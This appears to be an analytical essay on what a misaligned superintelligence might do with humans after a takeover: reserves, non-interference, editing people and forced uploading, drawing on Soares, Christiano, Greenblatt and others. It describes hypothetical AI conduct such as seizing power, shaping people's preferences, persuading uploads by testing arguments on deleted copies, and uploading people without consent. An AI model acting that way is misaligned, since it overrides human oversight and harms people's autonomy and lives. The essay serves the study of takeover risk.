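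Asking for consent doesn't remove the difficulty if the AI can influence the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people build their preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. An alignment method that checks only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. A superintelligence could probably talk Ruth into almost anything, so her agreement would show very little unless the AI also cared about how it got her to agree.

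The AI would need some way to tell good changes of mind from bad ones, which is hard even for developers who want to get it right. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, separates changes that an AI should take into account from those it should ignore. People's later choices may be the better guide if they are still learning what they think as they make a series of decisions, and their earlier ones if they have stopped considering all the information in front of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that finding out what someone would want with better information doesn't settle the matter, because a well-informed person can also come to value different things.

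But they matter less for Christiano's argument than for Ruth's happiness. He was asking whether a slightly kind AI would do something to people that they consider as bad as death. Ruth would object from the start to being killed, and an AI that listened to her would know this before it acted. Soares's reply shows how such an AI might still ruin her over many years, but not why it would ignore her when she asked it not to kill her.

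### Leaving people alone

A helper who is afraid of doing harm can always do less. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked Soares whether the worst case was just leaving the aliens alone. The commenter wouldn't give some aliens any power or wisdom if they feared that would spoil what those aliens wanted. The commenter also saw no reason to stop at the aliens' present preferences, because someone who cares about those can also care about how the aliens would like to reflect on them. On this view, doing right by someone means doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me".

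Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for an AI, including initial, developing and idealised preferences. They find that every one either tends to encourage unwanted influence or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. Their own proposal lets the AI follow a plan π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the plan's expected value to the person in state of mind θ, and π₀ is the plan of doing nothing. Every version of the person that could come about must consider the plan at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing passes the test. The researchers see this as a drawback for an assistant that people want to be useful, but for people under an all-powerful AI it would be a fairly good result.

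In this framework, doing nothing means leaving people as they would have been without the AI. After a takeover, that requires the AI to hold back much of its industry or protect people from its effects. So a preference for non-interference would protect people only if the AI counted the side effects of its own projects as interference.

A concern for boundaries would cover those side effects. Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight directly. If some aliens don't want to die, that itself is a reason not to kill them, even if killing them would be useful and would go unpunished. He doesn't think a nice agent should just add up everyone's preferences and maximise the total, partly because this would give weight to the wishes of sadists. Much of human ethics instead divides the world into areas that belong to different people and lets them do mostly as they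 like there.

Carlsmith's main example is a law-abiding group of people who most like to spend their money making paperclips. Their neighbours may find this a waste, but a liberal society treats it as no one else's business. He imagines the group becoming rich enough, by honest means, to turn most of the universe into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a secure backyard that is huge by today's standards. He would consider this a catastrophic waste of potential, but very different from killing everyone and taking their things. An AI that respected boundaries even slightly might leave people with something like those backyards.

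An AI that left people alone could avoid several of Soares's problems. It wouldn't have to decide whether Ruth should smoke or what would make her happiest, and it could leave the baby to its parents. One LessWrong user suggested that the simplest version of Soares's pseudokindness is strict non-intervention, where the helper treats people and their surroundings as a closed system and lets it run. The user added that outside influence can corrupt people, but that a closed system can also go wrong by itself, as when humans build a dangerous AI. The AI would almost certainly intervene in that case, since Soares gives the risk of a rival superintelligence as a reason to kill people.

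Respecting boundaries also leaves some choices open. Carlsmith asks when something becomes someone's property, and whether wild animals have a right to their territory. An AI could respect Ruth's body and house but decide that the sunlight was nobody's property. It would also have to decide when to cross a boundary to stop abuse inside it. Carlsmith thinks preventing torture can justify this, and he accepts that drawing such lines takes specific human values. He says humans have an unfinished ethic of this kind, but he doesn't claim that many other minds would arrive at it.

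An AI that seizes power is also less likely to have this sort of care than the other sorts. Carlsmith's examples of crossing the boundaries that matter most are killing people, taking their property and overthrowing their governments, and an AI has to do at least some of this to seize power. A wish for people to feel pleasure, or for humans to exist, would give it much less reason to hold back.

### Dead, or kept and altered

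During the exchange with Christiano, Soares became somewhat more willing to expect survivors. At first he guessed that there were so many ways to care about weak agents that people would mostly end up dead, though he hadn't tried to work out his confidence and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. By the end, still unsure where he would end up, he was moving towards the view that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought an AI's stray drives might commonly take the form of preferences about existing agents, and that this plausibly supported the idea "to a threshold of at least 1 in 1000."

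This was a real concession, but only about survival. Christiano had said he wasn't claiming that most minds would care about extrapolated volition. So by this point they disagreed less about whether a slightly kind AI would kill people than about whether people would like what it did instead.

Soares's claim that caring about preferences can mean many things is well supported, and the models by Carroll and colleagues show that several natural meanings lead an AI to change people in ways they would have rejected. His second claim, that an AI would probably settle on one of the bad meanings, rests on intuition about how minds acquire values. Christiano's claim that a helper who listens to objections won't kill the people it is helping is nearly true by definition, but whether an AI's slight care would include listening to objections is as much a matter of intuition as Soares's second claim.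 Christiano's evidence is how humans treat weaker creatures, and Soares doubts that even humans would simply give another species what it wanted. Carroll and colleagues give Christiano some indirect support by pointing out that people generally manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences should count.

In their 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares return to a stricter view. They write that an AI must care about people "in precisely the right way" to give them anything, and they think even a small enclosure of happy humans is unlikely. But they also suggest that an AI might preserve an edited version of humanity that it found more palatable. That AI would give people something without caring about them in the right way. Their claim is more convincing as a claim about whether people would be happy than about whether they would survive, since an AI with the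 wrong sort of care could keep people alive for a very long time.

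## Kept alive in a reserve

A reserve is a bounded place, on Earth or off it, where an AI keeps humans alive. It could be as large as the planet or as small as a compound for a few hundred people. How much the AI is willing to give up limits what people get, but its reason for keeping them matters more, because an AI that could satisfy its preference with a smaller reserve would have no reason to provide a larger one.

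### From a whole planet to a few hundred people

The most generous reserve is Earth, which the AI leaves alone while it takes the rest of space. Daily life might hardly change, but the night sky would. If the AI's probes flew at almost the speed of light and enclosed each star on arrival, Sirius would disappear from view about 17 years after the probes left, because they would take almost nine years to get there and the star's last light would take as long to reach Earth.

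An AI that only wanted people to live wouldn't preserve Earth, because keeping them in shelters would delay it less. To preserve Earth, it would have to care about people's claim to the life they already have. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that AIs trained on human culture are likely to acquire something like this respect for the boundaries of any being that matters morally. An AI with this respect wouldn't create humans if there were none, and it would treat a planet of octopus people just as well. But the commenter also thinks it might leave humanity only a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe. Respect for boundaries would therefore save Earth only if the AI thought those boundaries included Earth.

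If the AI left Earth completely alone, many people there would still know how to build a superintelligence. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In one of them, an AI called the Gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. People have plenty of robot helpers slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technological progress stops for good. The Gatekeeper has the goal of preventing a rival from the start, whereas a misaligned AI would adopt it to protect itself.

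Soares thinks it would be easier for an AI to kill people than to monitor them. That gives an AI that doesn't care about people a good reason to kill them, but it hardly matters to one already willing to delay its expansion for the sake of Earth. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that preserved Earth would therefore almost certainly supervise it too.

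An AI that cared about people but not about the planet would move them into shelters and use up the oceans and the biosphere. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks uploading people as less demanding than sheltering them, so the AI would need some reason not to upload them instead. Even a faint regard for people's wish to keep their bodies might be enough if shelters were only slightly more demanding. Shelters may also offer people less than Earth does only at the start. After a century the AI would have far more to give, and it could build the residents new land and seas. Giving them even a trillionth of the stars within reach would mean giving them at least a billion stars.

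The least generous reserve holds only a sample of humanity. An AI might keep one if it wanted humans to exist, or found them interesting, without caring about any particular person. Tegmark calls this AI the Zookeeper, and in Conn's summary the humans it keeps feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The AI could use a standard result in genetics to work out how many people it needed. A population with N breeding members loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation each generation. With 50 people, it would lose a third of its variation in a thousand years, and with 500 people only 4%. If the AI picked 500 people at random, each person now alive would have a one in 16 million chance of being chosen.

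Such an AI may not need to keep even a sample of people alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued people as relics might keep only a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post arguing that humanity will probably survive with a permanently tiny share of the universe, describes an AI that avoids the trouble of keeping people alive by letting everyone die and later restarting humanity from genetic data, using internet archives and a temporary society of AIs that pretend to be human. Living people are safe from this only if the AI wants humans to go on living without a break.

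Another commenter on the same post considers a reserve a fragile outcome, because people would die out if the AI valued them a little less, and it would share power with them if it valued them a little more. This is right about an AI that makes a linear comparison between people and its other aims, but not about one that sets a budget for people. If shelters delayed that second AI by a month, they would use about 17 trillionths of its resources, while giving people 1% would surely count as sharing power. Any share between those two figures could produce a reserve, and the higher is about 600 million times the lower.

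### What the AI would have to decide

Suppose the AI has moved everyone into shelters, including Ruth, the nurse who smokes and hasn't spoken to her brother since their mother's funeral. It now has to decide how they will live.

The AI would eventually have to limit the number of people, however generous it was. If it cured ageing and disease and the birth rate stayed the same, the population would grow by about 1.6% a year and double every 44 years. A trillionth of the Sun's output would initially provide 48 kilowatts per person, but after about 220 years it would provide only 1.5 kilowatts each, about what a small electric heater uses. With the Sun's entire output, they would reach that level after about 2,000 years. A free humanity would also run into limits eventually, so a cap on births wouldn't by itself mean the AI was a bad keeper.

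At the extreme, the AI could allow no children at all. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* doesn't count it as killing if an AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan and then lets civilisation end. Greenblatt, however, defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover, unless people themselves made an informed decision to stop. That would include a reserve where the AI prevented all births. The AI might instead choose who has children. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that even farmers on fairly personal terms with their cattle don't let them mate as they please.

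Whether Ruth may travel, and what she may build, depends on how the AI guards against a rival. It could ban advanced technology, or allow it and watch how people use it. A commenter on Soares's post suggested several superintelligent guards per person, and the AI could easily power that many. If each guard ran on 20 watts, like a human brain, five per person would use about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The guards could also run the machinery of the habitat, which the commenter compares to a retirement home.

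Soares had mentioned a future in which humanity is confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level," though he thought it unlikely. The commenter replied that an AI could avoid imposing either restriction while giving up little. A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly suggests that an AI could make people harmless by denying them direct access to the physical world, without changing how they think. For people with bodies, that might mean the AI operates every powerful machine on their behalf. Ruth could go almost anywhere, but the AI would always operate the vehicle and watch her.

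The guards would also have to decide when to intervene between residents. About 6 people in every 100,000 die by homicide each year. At that rate, someone who lived for a thousand years would have about a 6% chance of being murdered, so if the AI cured ageing but ignored murder, many residents would still be killed. The AI would also need a policy on harder cases, such as boxing matches, parents who hit their children and, if its concern for weak beings extended to chickens, slaughterhouses.

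Two of the bad outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would come from settling this badly. Keeping people apart would protect Ruth from her brother, but they would never make up. Granting people's spiteful wishes along with their kind ones would do more harm than refusing to interfere, because without the AI's help people would have only their own means of hurting each other. Granting spiteful wishes consistently is also hard, because the victims have wishes too, and the AI could satisfy everyone only by supplying substitute victims.

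The AI would also have to decide how far society may change. In another example, it freezes the values of the 2020s. An AI that had done the same in the 1820s would have kept slavery legal in the American South and in Britain's Caribbean colonies. People would notice frozen laws and could resent them, but they might never notice an AI steering society towards its own tastes, because each generation would sincerely hold the opinions the AI had led it to.

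An AI that kept people alive could still spoil their lives if it lacked a single human value. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't think this case is plausible, since engineers who could instil all the other values could almost surely stop the AI from escaping before they had finished.

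*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful. It argues that a superintelligence could control everything without making people's decisions for them, just as physics governs every atom in a person's body without coercing their will. An AI could pursue non-coercion like any other goal. But the laws of physics don't depend on anyone's preferences, whereas the AI would choose the cap on births, which machines to forbid and the rules about violence. These choices would shape the society inside the reserve even if the AI didn't want them to.

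### Editing people to suit the keeper

The AI could also change the residents themselves. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people's wish to preserve nature is mixed up with their other values. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and many would happily see malaria-carrying mosquitoes wiped out. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, whose flesh the larvae eat. With good enough technology, people might redesign the fly to numb its host or lay its eggs in plants. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent and make a new breed of people without loneliness or without music.

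How far it would go depends partly on how it regards small changes. Let d measure how much it edits people, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete redesign. Suppose that editing adds v·d to the satisfaction of its other tastes and subtracts w·d² from the satisfaction of its wish to preserve people. The AI stops editing when a further small change would gain it exactly as much as it lost, which happens at

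d = v/(2w).

If the AI's other tastes about people are a tenth as strong as its wish to preserve them, d is 0.05, so it edits them slightly. If those tastes are at least twice as strong as that wish, it redesigns people completely. If the loss is instead w·d, so that even small edits count in full proportion to their size, the AI leaves people as they are whenever v is less than w. An AI with only a trillionth of care for people as they are would then leave them unchanged only if its preferences about how they ought to be were even weaker.

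An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no such opinions. The comparison with screwworms works because people already sympathise with the animals that the larvae eat. However, Greenblatt notes that humans feature prominently in AI training, which makes stray preferences about them more likely. One of his examples, which he considers unlikely, is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. People have also treated screwworms less gently than in the redesign Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. Since the 1950s the United States has released enormous numbers of sterile flies to eradicate the species from whole regions, mainly because it kills cattle.

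Soares doesn't count it as survival if the AI keeps only a "facsimile" of humanity adjusted to its tastes. Greenblatt counts a modification as death if it turns the person into someone extremely different, or if the AI makes it without their informed consent and they would consider it as bad as dying. Smaller changes are harder to judge. If the AI removed someone's craving for cigarettes with their permission, nobody would say it had killed them, but if it then removed their grief without asking, they might not agree that they had survived.

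### Horses, elephants and condors

Horses are a useful comparison because people stopped needing them. The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%. Horse numbers later recovered to 6.65 million, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023), although counts vary a great deal by method. Soares argues that the horses that outlasted their economic usefulness survive because some people enjoy having them around. He writes that people would be "in the clear" if an AI enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make out of them.

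The recovery favoured particular kinds of horse. The American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report* (2023) describes how sport and recreation replaced useful work, and contrasts the fortunes of mules and donkeys with the breeding of Thoroughbreds. Few of the horses alive in 1920 would have lived until 1958 anyway, so owners could cause much of the decline by not breeding replacements, though they also sent many to slaughter. An AI that liked having humans around might similarly keep plenty of the kinds it preferred in its reserve, while most people alive at the takeover could have hardly any descendants there.

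Wild horses live in something closer to a reserve. A 1971 American law protects those on public land as symbols of the pioneer spirit. The Bureau of Land Management, which looks after them, recently estimated that more than 70,000 wild horses and burros live on land that it thinks can support about 26,000. It rounds up thousands of them, gives some mares contraceptives, and keeps around 60,000 more animals in corrals and pastures. In the fenced Kruger National Park, South African rangers killed more than 14,000 elephants between 1967 and 1994 to keep the herd at about 7,000. The California condor has fared better under captive breeding. The species was down to 27 birds when biologists caught the last wild one in 1987, and there are now more than 500. Many now live in the wild, but biologists still tag and track them, and recapture them to treat lead poisoning.

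These keepers meant well, but all of them interfered with the animals' numbers, breeding or movement, largely because land and money were short. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that species now face extinction when they are costly to preserve, and that farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing something useful. A mature superintelligence would have ample resources and no use for people, so it would have neither reason to treat them badly. This seems right for an AI that cares about each person. The argument is less reassuring if the AI cares about the population, as the managers at Kruger did, because such an AI might remove individuals whenever it thought the rest would be better off.

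People, unlike elephants, can also object to a plan. A keeper that listened to them would probably treat them much better than humans have treated any of these animals. But one commenter on the post asked why AIs trained on human data would do better than humans, given how humans have treated indigenous peoples. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty, then took them in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. An AI is less likely to be surprised by what a reserve contains. Still, the residents couldn't enforce its promise, so the promise would last only as long as the AI had reasons to keep it.

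### What a good reserve would be worth

Suppose the AI manages all this well. The residents are healthy, they can travel and have children, their society can change, and the AI leaves their minds alone.

People who care mainly about their own lives and their families' may get most of what they want from a reserve. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. Ruth, who has smoked for more than thirty years, might live much longer in a good reserve than she would have in a world without AI. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to expect a high quality of life. Once a superintelligence has set aside resources for people, using them well would take it hardly any more effort than using them badly.

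Soares disputes that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and those they love. He agrees that many would say so, but guesses that they would change their minds on reflection. He mainly wants the future of the physical universe to be wonderful, and by that standard a reserve is a near-total loss, because even if people received a billionth of everything within reach, they would lose the other 99.9999999%. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky call this a "cosmic-scale tragedy", because people could have filled the stars with "love and laughter and life." Christiano is more hopeful about survival, but he too cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation.

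Some residents would feel the loss personally. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that they could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because they wouldn't have enough matter. A tiny share of resources would also limit how long people and their civilisation could last after the stars burn out, though this limit is very remote for ordinary human lives. If the AI fed the mass of one Sun-like star into a black hole and captured 5.7% of it as energy, it could supply 8 billion people with 48 kilowatts each for nearly 10²⁴ years. Most of the loss therefore falls on people who want to become much more than human, and on the far larger number who might have lived among the other stars.

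Even people who care only about their own lives might object to living only as long as the AI chooses. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be slavery however kind the owner was. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines domination as the power to interfere arbitrarily in another's choices, whether or not that power is ever used. Citizens can be free under a government because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but people in a reserve could not overthrow the AI. Sparrow expects people in this position to pander to the AI, as dogs and cats work to please their owners.

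Sparrow's argument applies equally to a superintelligence that cares about people in exactly the right way, as long as people couldn't resist it. It therefore doesn't show that a good reserve is worse than life under a fully benevolent AI. It gives people who value freedom a reason to want neither, and Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

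## Stored, uploaded or simulated

An AI could also keep people as data. It would scan their brains, let its industry destroy their bodies along with the rest of Earth, and store the scans on its computers. People discussing AI takeover often use "uploading" for several things the AI might do next, which differ greatly in how much they would benefit someone alive today.

### Four outcomes for one person

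Suppose the AI scans the brain of Ruth, the nurse, on the day it clears her town. If it stores the scan and never runs it, she experiences nothing more, as if she had died under anaesthetic. Greenblatt agrees that an upload paused for ever counts as dead.

If the AI runs the scan a million years later, whoever wakes up remembers lying down in the scanner as if it were a moment ago. Ruth's town is gone, and so is her brother unless the AI scanned him too.

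The AI could instead start running the scan immediately, along with everyone else's, in a simulation of the world they knew. Life there might look much the same just after the takeover as it did before.

Finally, the AI might use what it had learned from human writing to invent people, without scanning anyone. They might include a nurse with a life very like Ruth's. Greenblatt doesn't count such people as survivors unless they have some real connection to people now living.

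| Outcome | What Ruth gets if an upload of her is her | What Ruth gets if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Scan stored and never run | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scan run later | Her life resumes after a gap she doesn't notice | Nothing, though someone with her memories lives |
| Continuous upload | Her life goes on in a simulated world | Nothing, though someone with her memories lives |
| Humans who never lived | Nothing | Nothing |

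An AI without time to scan everyone might preserve their brains chemically and scan them later, but those scans might not produce a working emulation. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* describes a survey of 312 neuroscientists, led by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University. They largely agreed that memories have a physical basis that doesn't depend on the brain staying active, but disagreed about what it is. Their median estimate of the chance that someone could build a working emulation from a preserved brain was about 40%. A superintelligence would presumably know more than they do, but it couldn't recover information that the preservation had destroyed.

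### Why a weak preference might settle for data

Storing brain scans would take very little matter. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If ten bytes were enough to describe each one, a scan would fill a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Researchers have already stored data in DNA at about 215 petabytes per gram, and at that density scans of all 8 billion people would weigh about 37 tonnes. If a usable scan needed a thousand times as much data, they would weigh about 37,000 tonnes, which one large cargo ship could carry.

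Scanning people also lets the AI put off deciding what to do with them. In the weeks after a takeover, it may not have worked out what it wants for people, or whether it wants them at all. If it lets them die unscanned, it can't bring them back later. Storing their scans lets it spend a thousand years on questions such as whether a person should smoke before it decides whether to run the scans.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thought this flexibility would make scans the natural choice for an AI that hoped to hand people over to someone else who wanted them. The AI would have to decide before it had built its largest computers, and before it knew who else was out there or what they would like. With stored scans, it could satisfy almost anyone, even by rebuilding the solar system and putting people back in it. The only exceptions would be those who insisted that the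 original solar system had continued without a break, which the commenter considered a strangely specific thing to care about.

Keeping this option open is worth something to the AI, but perhaps not enough to save everyone. Suppose the AI sees a one in a thousand chance that it, or someone it meets, will later be willing to trade a galaxy for humanity. The scans are then worth a thousandth of a galaxy to it on average. Since each year of delay loses about three galaxies, the AI would wait just under three hours to collect the scans. In that time it might scan a few cities. It would also have little reason to scan everyone else, because anyone who wanted humans as curiosities might be satisfied with ten thousand of them.

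Scans that an AI keeps for possible later use could easily stay in storage forever. The AI could always wait another year and lose nothing, so it would run them only if something made it want people now rather than eventually. Another commenter on the notes thought the AI was very unlikely ever to meet anyone who cared about humans. Greenblatt replied that almost any motive would be enough for the AI to run the scans, but that doesn't apply if it made them only to keep its options open.

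### Why upload anyone by force?

A scan is small, but the AI's main loss is still the delay while it rounds people up. Greenblatt expects this delay to be nearly as long for scans as for shelters.

If the choice depended only on how much an AI would give up for people, it would therefore choose scans over shelters only if it would accept the delay for scans but not the longer delay for shelters. That range may be narrow. Suppose the share an AI will give up lies between a trillionth and a billionth, with each factor of ten equally likely. If scans took a trillionth and shelters took twice as much, the AI would give up enough for scans but not for shelters in about 10% of cases. If shelters took 17 times as much as scans, this would rise to 41%.

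The AI that would give only a trillionth of its resources is at the bottom of this range, so that share is more likely to cover nothing but scans. Christiano similarly told Soares in 2023 that he thought the difference between dying and having one's brain stored was important at a trillionth of kindness, but that at a billionth he didn't think people would have to die at all.

Greenblatt doubts that an AI that has the resources to provide shelters would have a reason to upload people who object. He expects much of an AI's effort to keep people alive to come from a wish to give them what they want, in a sense they would recognise. He thinks it would be natural for such an AI not to upload people who consider uploading to be death, unless there were no better options.

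The commenter who favoured scans disagreed, and thought that even among somewhat nice AIs, very few would keep humans exactly as they are. The AI might reasonably conclude that it knew better than Ruth what she would want after a month's thought, and that she would want to be an upload. The commenter wasn't sure that most people would, or should, refuse once they understood the situation.

The argument from flexibility favours shelters if they take only slightly more resources. An AI that keeps Ruth alive can scan her whenever it likes, but if it scans her and destroys her body, it can't get the original back. So a cautious AI that was unsure whether an upload would really be Ruth would have good reason to keep her body while it considered the question. It would have to choose between the body and the upload at the start only if it were short of time or its scanning method destroyed the brain.

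### Consent, and what counts as death

Greenblatt's estimates of how many people would die after a takeover depend on a broad definition of death. It includes drastic or unwanted changes to a person's mind, and uploading someone without their consent unless they would accept it on reflection.

The definition also counts an upload as death if the person rejects it because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. This makes sense as a way of adding up harm, but it means nobody could tell on the day of the scan whether Ruth had died. She would count as alive if the AI ran her scan in a pleasant village and she came to accept it, but as dead if the village was miserable and she rejected the upload because of it, even though the upload would still be running.

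The exchange under Greenblatt's notes was about how much such consent would count. The commenter imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between dying, living in a shelter, and becoming uploads with a standard of living perhaps a thousand times higher than in the shelter. The commenter thought most people would choose uploading after reflection, but called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best" and said that most people, given their current beliefs, would still regard uploading as closer to death than to survival. The commenter suggested an online poll to see whether the results would change either participant's mind.

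Greenblatt agreed that a forced upload is hard to classify if the person later accepts it, especially if the AI did it because it knew they would. He was tempted not to call it death. But he didn't think the answer mattered much, because counting every upload without informed consent as a death wouldn't change his numbers much. He was surprised that so much of the disagreement depended on this question, since he expected most AIs that saved people to save their bodies.

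An AI that could scan 8 billion people could certainly ask them first, but their agreement means less when the AI has created the danger it is offering to save them from. If its factories are about to boil the oceans and Ruth can only choose between the scanner and death, her agreement shows that she prefers a chance of survival to none, not that she believes the upload will be her. Her answer would mean much more if the AI also offered her a decent shelter and would honour a refusal.

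An AI that predicts Ruth would agree later still has not asked her. In England, an adult who is capable of deciding can refuse a blood transfusion even if she will die without it. Her doctors must respect that, even if they are right that she would be glad to be alive next year. They have more freedom when a patient is unconscious and nobody knows her wishes. An AI in a great hurry might claim to be in that position because it has no time to ask Ruth, but it would have chosen to hurry.

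Asking the upload would be even less useful. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, points out that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about uploading would stay enthusiastic, simply because it was faithful. If Ruth was a sceptic, her upload might be surprised to remember her whole life and feel as though she had survived, but she would feel this whether or not the original Ruth was dead. An AI that could edit her could also easily make her say that she didn't mind.

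In the 2023 exchange, Soares said that most people he met doubted that an upload would be them. He thought most people would call it death if an AI's industry destroyed their bodies and the AI later ran a backup of their brains. For that reason, and because he thought such outcomes unlikely, he hadn't felt he needed to mention them when he said that he expected everyone to die. Christiano partly persuaded him that leaving them out could mislead people. Soares considered adding a footnote to say that "everyone will die" didn't rule out an AI or aliens later running some simulation of those people, though he didn't think this would be much comfort.

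One reader of Greenblatt's notes guessed that a large part of the population would find all these alternatives more frightening than an ordinary death. Many religious people hope that their souls will live on, and might well prefer dying to being uploaded by an AI and traded to aliens for a zoo.

### Is the upload the same person?

Ruth might not survive as an emulation, for two separate reasons. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that an emulation of a human brain needn't be conscious, unless one takes the functionalist view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Even a conscious emulation might not be the person whose brain was copied.

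Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological view, a person survives if things like their memories, character and intentions continue, so a good enough upload could be Ruth. On the biological view, Ruth is a living human animal, so she dies with her body. Others think identity depends on a further fact beyond these, such as having the same soul, and no scan could show whether the upload had it.

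The psychological view has a problem if the AI starts two uploads from one scan. Both remember being Ruth. But a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics explains that they can't both be numerically identical to her (one and the same thing), because they would then be identical to each other. They aren't, since one could die while the other lived on. The post compares this to the roughly 1 in 200 early embryos that split into identical twins. Neither twin is the original embryo, and it's unclear whether the embryo has survived or two others have replaced it.

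Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading a person is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, in which case the same person could exist in many copies. He points out that the leading theories of personal identity assume instead that a mind is a particular thing. Walker (2011), by contrast, argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading raises no harder questions about identity than the cases philosophers have long discussed, in which a person moves from one body to another.

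Some people would accept an upload if machines replaced their brain cells a few at a time, but would call it death if a machine scanned their brain and built a copy. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) argues against treating the two procedures differently. It also separates identity from survival. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and nobody says that the patient has only half survived, even if they think the person has changed. Gradual replacement is probably slower. If so, an AI with 44 hours to spare would use scan-and-copy, which more people would consider death.

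In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question about whether a person survives uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces their brain. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, and 28% that the person survives. Philosophers were more evenly divided on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. This suggests that many philosophers think a person can't survive copying of any kind, and that some others think a person could survive as a physical copy but not as a digital one.

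On the general question of personal identity, 44% favoured the psychological view and 19% the biological one. Many more favoured the psychological view than expected a person to survive uploading, so some of them probably doubt that an emulation would be conscious or would continue a person's psychology in the right way. The results are only a rough guide, because fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of those who answered the uploading question had volunteered for extra questions.

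*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports a survey of 1,007 people on whether they morally approved of uploading. Those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their existence mattered approved least, which fits the guess about religious people. Futurism's *Why are we not surprised?* cites an American poll in which only 19% of lower-income respondents would want a technology firm to download their mind into a computer. Neither survey covered what people would choose if their planet were about to become uninhabitable. More people might accept uploading then, but the commenter distrusted that sort of consent.

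An AI that acted on what people say they want would therefore probably have to build shelters for most of them. It could upload the minority who wanted that, and so need somewhat fewer shelters.

### Life on the AI's computers

People who think an upload would be them have more to gain from uploading and more to fear. The biostasis survey makes this point about running a person's mind on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have that person's interests at heart. If Ruth's upload is someone else, what happens to it does not happen to her, though it may still happen to a person.

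The AI would have far more power over an uploaded Ruth than over Ruth in a shelter. It could pause her for a century between two words of a sentence, and she wouldn't notice. It could also copy her. If it wanted her permission to remove her grief for her mother, it could try a different argument on each of a thousand copies, delete the copies, and then present an argument that had worked to the original upload. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of persuading her, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99.99%. She would know about only her own conversation with the AI, and would believe that she had made up her own mind.

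Some people wouldn't object to the deletions as such. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the view that a person consists mainly of memories, so creating and deleting copies may sometimes be permissible as long as the memories persist. In this case the memories wouldn't persist, because the AI would have no reason to let Ruth remember a thousand attempts to persuade her.

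She also couldn't leave, because she would have no body to go back to, and she could die only if the AI allowed it. Needing permission to die may matter a great deal to some people, since 41% of the philosophers who answered another question in the PhilPapers survey said they wouldn't choose immortality. She also couldn't check what was outside. *Varieties of doom* describes people living inside an AI that surrounds them at every scale but that they never see, and anything they meet may be the AI in disguise. Ruth might finally make up with her brother and never know whether the AI had scanned him or was imitating him.

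Other uploads could be dangerous too. The Alignment Forum post *3. Uploading* points out that uploads wouldn't be aligned with each other, because humans aren't. In another example from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that can't spare much matter for people, so it digitises their brains, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment rule a "lonely clump of computers" as dictators until the stars die out.

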